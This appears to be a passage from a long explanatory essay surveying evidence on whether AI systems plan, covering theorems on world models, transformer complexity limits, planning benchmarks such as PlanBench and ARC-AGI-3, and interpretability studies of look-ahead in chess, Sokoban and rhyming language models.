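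François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, is mainly concerned with unfamiliar problems. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that enthusiasm for ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and intelligence. Unlike LeCun, he has been willing to credit language models with some intelligence once they reason at test time.

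### Competent agents and the models they contain

Brooks's claim can be challenged mathematically because it concerns what an agent must know to succeed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note that Brooks has looked largely right in practice, since developers have trained agents without explicit models that cope with a wide range of tasks. They then prove that an agent that is good enough at enough goals has learned a world model anyway.

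Their agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes the full history so far and a goal, and outputs an action. Its environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one in full. Every state is reachable from every other, and the odds that an action leads from one state to another never change. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either on the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained into a sequence, and sequences can be joined by "or", so completing any one of them counts as success. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

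Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a *failure rate*, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent can reach a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition does not restrict how the agent picks its actions.

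Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a gate, and an observer wants to work out from the robot's choices how often the lever works. The observer has the robot press either a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. The robot achieves its goal if it pressed red and the gate opens at most 70 times, or if it pressed blue and the gate opens more than 70 times. The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so its only real decision is which button to press, and it does best by pressing the one that goes with the likelier outcome.

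The observer then asks again with other numbers in place of 70. Suppose the lever really opens the gate 70 per cent of the time. The chance of more than 69 openings is about 55 per cent, and the chance of at most 70 is about 54 per cent. A robot with a δ of 0.1 therefore has to press blue when the number is 69 and red when it is 70, since the wrong button would lower its chance of success by more than a tenth. The observer can estimate the probability as 0.70 from this switch, without anyone pulling the lever.

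Richens and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that works for any such agent and environment. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state, and P̂ is the estimate that the algorithm extracts from the policy, then for n greater than 1:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.033 at a depth of 501. Greater depth can make up for a great deal of unreliability. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 501, the estimate is still within 0.1 of the true probability.

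For rare events, however, the bound can be larger than the probability. When P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 51, the bound is 0.021, about twice P. The agent could behave as if a one-in-a-hundred accident never happened and still meet the definition. This is worrying because it means a generally competent agent could have an inaccurate picture of unlikely disasters.

The definition is also very demanding, since an agent that always fails at even one kind of goal does not meet it. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fell short of it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on recordings of random behaviour, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The researchers' algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned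 to handle deeper goals.

A sceptic could object that the goals in the proof are peculiar. Pressing the right button amounts to betting correctly on how often a gate will open, so an agent that does this reliably would be expected to know the odds. Richens and colleagues expect the same result to hold for other sets of tasks, but they prove it only for two families of such goals. The theorem also covers only general agents. It doesn't apply to a network that only plays chess to win, which has a single goal, or to Allen.

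In a second theorem, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if it cares only about the immediate outcome. Suppose all the robot's goals must be met on the next step. If it wants the gate open, it pulls the lever as long as no other action is more likely to work. It does so whether the lever works 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, so an observer learns nothing about the odds. World models become necessary only when goals span several steps.

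The original proof covers only agents that always act the same way in the same situation and can see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can see only in part, so it comes much closer to covering robots and software agents. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires a δ below one half. In the two-button example, a robot that tossed a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, whatever the odds of the gate opening, so its choices would reveal nothing about those odds. Cifuentes also shows that the proof works with much simpler goals, each offering a choice between just two sequences.

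None of this shows that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. An observer could extract the lever's odds just as easily from an enormous table listing the right button for every version of the gate question, although a program that looks up entries never predicts anything. The theorem therefore counts heavily against the ambitious part of Brooks's idea, that an agent could be generally competent without knowledge of consequences. It leaves open whether an agent could acquire that knowledge in training and then act on it by pattern recognition.

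### What one pass cannot compute

Another argument that pattern recognition alone is not enough comes from complexity theory. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. A longer problem gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of calculations that can build on one another in a single pass stays the same. Deciding whether a STRIPS planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, and hard problems of this kind seem to need a great many calculations in sequence.

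William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They showed that if the precision of the numbers inside a transformer grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, a standard assumption, the transformer can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. A program with logarithmic memory can solve all of them, and a classical theorem shows that programs with polynomial memory can solve strictly more. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as anything programs with polynomial memory can solve, so it lies outside TC⁰. Under this assumption, no fixed-depth transformer can answer every planning problem correctly in one pass, whatever its training. This conclusion does not depend on any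 unproved conjecture.

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation, because it runs another pass for each new word and can read what it has already written. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, for a thousand swaps. Most complexity theorists believe that a fixed-depth transformer can't follow shuffles of unlimited length in one pass, though nobody has proved it. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, with a small change to the architecture, transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time.

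Written reasoning does not let a model escape the worst case in planning. The hardest planning problems are not known to be in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If they were, P would equal PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects. A model could in principle write exponentially many steps, but a problem with 100 true-or-false facts has about 10^30 possible states, and visiting them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

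This result does not show that general intelligence needs planning, because any fast search faces the same worst cases. People presumably face them too, and they are generally intelligent without being able to solve every STRIPS problem. The limit also applies only when problem size is unbounded. For problems up to any given size, a big enough network could in principle store all the answers. The result therefore rules out a perfect one-pass planner, but not one that does well on the planning problems people actually have.

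It is also uncertain whether the newest models have a fixed depth. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", but only in passing and without evidence. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it outputs a word. If the number of loops is always the same, the model is equivalent to a deeper fixed-depth transformer and the argument still applies. If the number grows with the difficulty of the problem, the argument would need revising.

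### Planning done in advance

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 is the best-known demonstration of how much one pass can achieve, but it learned from Stockfish's estimates of about 15 billion moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, which adds up to roughly 24 years of searching on a single processor. Ruoss and colleagues call the method amortised planning, by analogy with a cost that a business spreads over many years.

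The network had two weaknesses that a planner would be less likely to have. In completely won positions, it gave nearly every sensible move a winning chance of about 99 per cent, so it sometimes played one such move after another without delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish finish these games. The network also saw only the current position, so it could not tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and produce a draw. Both weaknesses involve how moves relate to each other, and the network chose each move separately.

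Chess therefore suggests only that pattern recognition can replace planning where something else has already planned for many similar cases and the learner can copy the results. Language models may benefit in the same way, since much of their training text comes from people who thought ahead before writing. But nobody can supply 15 billion worked examples of a situation that has never come up, so a fair test of general intelligence needs unfamiliar problems.

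### PlanBench

To test this concern, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group introduced PlanBench in 2022, a set of planning problems whose solutions a program can check. The best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. PlanBench also includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same logic but gives the actions irrelevant names such as "attack" and "feast". The new names would affect a system that relies on having read about blocks, but not one that plans from preconditions and effects.

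In early tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems and fewer than one in twenty of the disguised ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24 per cent of bigger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, while a classical planner solved them all in a fraction of a second each.

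Progress since then has been quick. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared language models with LAMA, a strong classical planner, on new and harder problems from several domains. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA when the names in the problems were meaningful. Disguising the names still hurt GPT-5's performance, but far less than it had hurt that of earlier models.

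The gap between GPT-4's results on the two versions of Blocksworld is strong evidence that it mostly matched its answers to familiar text. The 2023 claim that such models couldn't plan reliably was correct. The improvement since then refutes the stronger claim that a system trained to predict text can never produce reliable plans for problems of this size without an outside checker. But the improvement came with models that reason before they answer, so it doesn't show that a better pattern recogniser would have been enough.

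### ARC-AGI-3

Unlike PlanBench, which tells the solver what the actions do and what the goal is, the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives no instructions. It is a collection of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, in which a player has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do, build a model of the game, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers checked that each differed from existing video games.

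The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who were new to the game. Thinking does not count against the score, so a player does well by experimenting little and reasoning a lot. Trying actions at random uses many actions, which lowers the score. The designers ran a million random steps on each game to confirm that no level after the first could be won by luck.

The public games may be easier to cheat. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reports that trivial strategies, such as repeating one action up to 200 times, work on all 25 public games, and concludes that only the private games test intelligence. This finding is a little hard to reconcile with the score of zero for Liew's own random player, but it is still a good reason to give more weight to scores on games that the models' developers haven't seen.

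When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The benchmark's designers thought such results showed a gap between AI and human intelligence, and suspected that models can reason well only in familiar areas.

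Part of the gap came from the harness, the software that connected the models to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI's researchers changed the settings to keep the reasoning and have the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it needed about a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, so the low score partly reflected the repeated loss of its earlier reasoning and plans.

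In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on games that ARC Prize does not release to the public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used a harness called the Provider Adapter, which carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one action to the next and summarises long histories. In the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize tested the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

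| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it clearly wasn't trying things at random. Astra also scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none" (bottom row), but this doesn't show that it can play these games by pattern recognition alone. That setting keeps the record of earlier turns, and the model could still write notes in the Standard harness, so the run doesn't isolate what Astra can do in a single pass.

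Astra's notes in the Standard harness are better evidence of how it played. In them, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and the moves it intended to make. One entry lists three changes to make in order: extend one mechanism, retract a second, then shorten the first. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs are a world model and a planner in the classical sense, and Astra built them itself during the game.

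These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions. They conflict less with what he said in Seoul, where he accepted that language models do well with predictable sequences and said the difficulty lay in the physical world. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, with clear rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, felt vindicated that a leading model now builds symbolic models of the world, which he has recommended for nearly a decade. He also asked how robust the ability is and expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

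### Is written reasoning still pattern recognition?

Most of the dispute is now about how to classify a model that writes out its reasoning. The model produces each word in one pass or a small fixed number of passes, without explicit search, so a defender of the scaling view can say that pattern recognition solved ARC-AGI-3. But the same argument would make MuZero a pattern recogniser, because each call to its network is a single bounded computation. MuZero plans by calling the network repeatedly in a loop to compare possible futures.

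It makes more sense to classify the whole process that leads to an action. If a model writes that extending one arm would block another, decides to retract the other arm first, and then does so because of what it wrote, it has chosen an action based on predicted consequences, which is a loose form of planning done in writing. A model that writes out a memorised recipe for the same puzzle produces similar-looking text without planning.

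It is hard to tell the two apart by reading the text. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers on mazes, with a record of a search algorithm's steps before each solution. They trained others with mismatched records, taken from different mazes. The second group solved about as many mazes as the first, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds. Evidently the intermediate text can help a network without describing how it solves the problem. The finding doesn't apply directly to Astra, because these were small networks with one narrow task and Astra's shorthand kept track of real features of the games. But it does mean that a written plan is not sufficient evidence of planning.

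The clearest comparison is between models with and without this written stage. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on the original 2019 ARC puzzles in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and data. Models that reason first had nearly solved them, and Astra scores 98.5 per cent. Some of that success may come from practice on similar puzzles, since the designers noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC numbering for colours though their instructions never mentioned it. Practice is a weaker explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3, whose private games are meant to differ from the public ones.

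Pattern recognition in the strict sense, with one bounded computation for each decision, has so far produced excellent specialists but no general problem-solver. The systems closest to general problem-solving run a pattern recogniser in a loop, with a memory of its earlier results. This describes only what developers have managed to build. The theorems don't rule out a network that learns enough about consequences to do without the loop, and the loop doesn't show how much look-ahead already happens inside each pass.

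## Do trained networks plan internally?

Any look-ahead within a forward pass would happen in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Researchers call planning in the activations, without any written steps, *latent planning*. A strong chess move or a coherent paragraph doesn't prove that a network planned this way, since learned regularities can also produce them. To find out, researchers have to examine the activations.

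### Reading, changing and preparing

The simplest method is *probing*. Researchers record a network's activations while it runs and train a small separate program, a probe, to predict something the network hasn't done yet, such as its move after next. Many probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each activation by a learned weight and add the results. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so if it predicts well, the activations probably already contain the information.

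However, the network may not be using that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many numbers ahead, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by altering its activations. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value from a different input (patching), or add a chosen set of numbers to the activations (steering). If altering the apparent representation of a future move changes the move the network makes now, the network was relying on that representation.

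Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning in language models. The representation of a planned word must cause the model both to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that prepares for it, which they call backward planning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so this would only be forward planning.

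### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network of the chess engine Leela with search turned off. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has computed about any square.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move. They discarded the ones that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because those might not require look-ahead, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece will reach h4 until two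 moves later.

The researchers made a slightly altered version of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. Patching the square where the third move would land, in layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

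The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for one trained on an untrained copy of the network.

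Leela's network therefore seems to do more than recognise patterns. In difficult tactical positions, it represents a future move and uses that representation to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained is similar in design and strength, so it may look ahead too. But they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show that Leela's network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looked depended heavily on the position. Garfinkel had guessed that a network would need far more than eight layers to do the equivalent of a search in one pass. Leela's network, which has 15, seems to do at least part of such a search.

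The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead favours, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a network failed to look ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Both groups showed signs of look-ahead. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

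### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's network learned to imitate the choices of a search program, so its look-ahead might be a compressed copy of that program's planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards alone, with no planner to copy and no built-in world model or search procedure. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the level impossible to finish. The agent's network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its memory over from one move to the next.

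Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner in this game would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both far more accurately from the network's memory than similar probes did from the board. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

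The researchers then followed how the routes developed. Some grew forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, several at a time, much as a STRIPS planner can search in either direction. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The decoded plans became more accurate during these runs.

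To test whether the agent relied on these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could take either a short path or a long one. They took the set of numbers that a probe associated with "never step here" and added it to the squares on the short path. At the start of the long path, they added the numbers for stepping that way. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when the numbers came from untrained probes. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for untrained probes.

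This is good evidence of loose planning in Carlsmith's sense. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the agent evaluates its plans, which rests mainly on examples of routes that changed. Extra time improves the agent's decisions, a property that Garfinkel found missing in AlphaGo without search. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as the representations that the probes read. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

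### Rhymes

Looking ahead is more obviously useful for playing board games than for predicting text. Most of a language model's early training consists of predicting the next word, which it might do well enough without preparing for later ones. Poetry is a convenient test of whether a model plans ahead, because a rhyming line has to make sense and end with a suitable word.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

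When the researchers suppressed those features, the model used another rhyme, "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with grey clouds and falling rain, and inserting "green" changed its second line to "And all the world is wet and green."

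The experiment is evidence of both forward and backward planning. The model resembles a planner that starts with the goal and looks for steps that lead to it. The experiment does not show that the model predicted how each possible line would turn out and picked the better one, so it falls a little short of showing planning in the fullest sense.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their first task required looking ahead by one word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct.

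The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model chose between "a" and "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying the features' strength by five made "an" much more likely where the models had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

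Hanna and Ameisen argue that the models do more than recall "an accountant" as a stock phrase, because they also plan when they complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1", which is much less likely to be stored as a unit. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the feature for "accountant" just happens to raise the probability of "an" directly. When they strengthened the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of the influence must run through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an".

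The models did much worse at planning couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. The researchers also tested whether the earlier words in these altered second lines made the new rhyme easier to reach. With the last word removed, the models reached the new rhyme about as often from the altered lines as from the original ones, so the earlier words had done little to prepare for it.

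Hanna and Ameisen traced the larger models' processing and found that the models start the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, the models retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line and find a word that fits. They occasionally prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

They suggest that training may be partly responsible. During pre-training, a model always continues from text someone else wrote, so it never has to continue from a badly prepared line of its own. During reinforcement learning, a model does continue from its own text, which could put more pressure on it to plan. If this is right, results from older or lightly trained models may understate latent planning in current ones.

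### A rhyme that most models store but do not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more models, with up to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, typically about eight tokens (words or parts of words) before the rhyme. The probes did far better than similar probes that looked eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, they also did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. Taken alone, these results could suggest that planning ahead for rhymes is common in large models.

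Researchers used activation patching to test whether models use the rhyme information that probes found at the line break. They took pairs of opening lines with different rhymes and replaced the activations at one position with those from the other line. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break redirected the model to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect in any layer. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line and hardly used the rhyme information at the line break.

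*What's the plan?* (2026) used steering to study models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. According to Ma and Rui, it found that most of these models also kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line.

Even the result for Gemma-3-27B is fairly limited. The 63 per cent figure comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent. The experiment also tested only which rhyme the model reached, not whether the earlier words led up to it. The Qwen models fell short on the latter in Hanna and Ameisen's study. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore remains the best example of a language model that planned a line backwards from its rhyme.

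It is unclear why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models. Model size alone does not explain it, because the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not use the rhyme at the line break. The researchers also used different methods on different models, so the results are not strictly comparable.

### What a model holds before it reasons

A model that writes out its reasoning could in principle work out all the steps before writing any of them. Two studies from 2026 looked for such a plan, and both found something much vaguer.

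In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a walled grid to a goal square, one step at a time. A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but located walls poorly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

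The researchers also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66 per cent of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, and 42 per cent of the time using activations recorded before. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were slightly better, but the probe still predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing among four directions would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes across a grid often continue in the same direction for several squares.

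Patching gave weaker evidence. When the researchers changed the activations in a single layer at the places where the probes had worked, the agent's choices did not change. They could change its moves only by patching every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. The experiments therefore show that a rough plan can be read from the model, but not that the model follows it.

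*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 kinds of task to test Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on those tasks. One task, Parity, was to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Until the model had counted the last digit, a probe predicted the final answer no better than a coin toss. Immediately afterwards, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 97 per cent in the smaller model and 94 per cent in Qwen3-32B.

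For questions that depend more on general knowledge, the probe could often detect a likely answer near the start of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations hold the gist of the answer rather than a precise plan for reaching it.

The Parity result doesn't rule out planning, since someone can plan to add up a long column of figures without knowing the total. Other results from Xu and colleagues bear more directly on whether the models had a plan. Their probes generally could not predict how long the reasoning would be, except in tasks where the length of the question indicated it. The probes could usually predict the next couple of words, but they predicted further ahead only in tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern. A different kind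 of probe might find more, but these results do not suggest that the models had worked out their reasoning steps before writing them.

### More steps between words

These limits partly reflect the fixed number of layers in most transformers, which restricts how many calculations can build on one another before the model writes a word. Later passes can use activations from earlier ones, but this doesn't lengthen the chain of calculations, because each layer can use only results from lower layers. Writing a word does lengthen the chain, but a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations used to choose it consist of thousands of numbers.

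Looped transformers run the same layers several times before they output a word, which lengthens the chain of calculation without adding any written text. Researchers call this *recurrent depth*. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs through its 22 layers twice. It applies 44 layers of calculation to each word but stores parameters for only 22. Another model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

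Some designs let the number of loops vary. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment with a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose users could choose how many times to run its middle layers. The benefit mostly levelled off after about eight loops on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but the model kept improving with more loops on mathematics and programming problems. In a separate study, looping helped networks solve multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed how much information they could memorise. Loops therefore seem to help a network use what it knows in longer chains of steps.

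Recurrent depth, which means running the same layers in a loop, could matter for latent planning because each loop can build on a prediction the network has just made. But a network can also use the extra loops to recall facts or do arithmetic, so recurrent depth alone doesn't mean that it plans.

It is still uncertain whether GPT-6 Astra works this way. The news site The Information reported shortly before Astra's release in September 2026 that the model uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Raschka wrote later that month. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of calculation in its leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would fit either a model that loops a few times or one that has more layers and doesn't loop. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops in some form, though he attributes most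 of its performance to better training methods and data.

### Answering in one word

Whatever its design, Astra seems able to do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Early indications were that it could solve competition mathematics problems this way that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Subramani suspected that Astra might have seen the problems in training, so wrote new questions that combine several facts and tested Astra on them in September 2026.

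In one set of questions, the models had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor. The city is always Belgrade, but some versions describe it indirectly, which adds steps. The models had to answer immediately in one word, and OpenAI's software recorded zero reasoning tokens.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
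|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As the capital furthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as one would expect if it were working through the steps internally. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

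Subramani's test was informal and used only 24 prompts, most of them run 20 times on each model. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how well it would answer others. A model might also skip a step, for example by associating the Danube with Belgrade without comparing the capitals along it. Subramani suggests that looping might explain the improvement, because a second run through the same layers gives a network another chance to look up a stored fact. The test can't show whether the improvement came from looping or from better training.

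Answering these questions isn't planning either, since the model follows a chain of facts and doesn't choose between actions. The results are relevant because planning also requires steps that depend on one another, and Astra can apparently carry out more of these steps in its activations than Sol can. Reasoning that a model does not write down is harder for people to inspect.

### From a couplet to a week's work

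Some trained networks plan internally, at least in the loose sense, but over short distances. The language models that planned a rhyme prepared for a word about eight tokens ahead. The Sokoban agent planned routes through a whole level, but it could see the entire board, and nothing moved unless the agent moved it.

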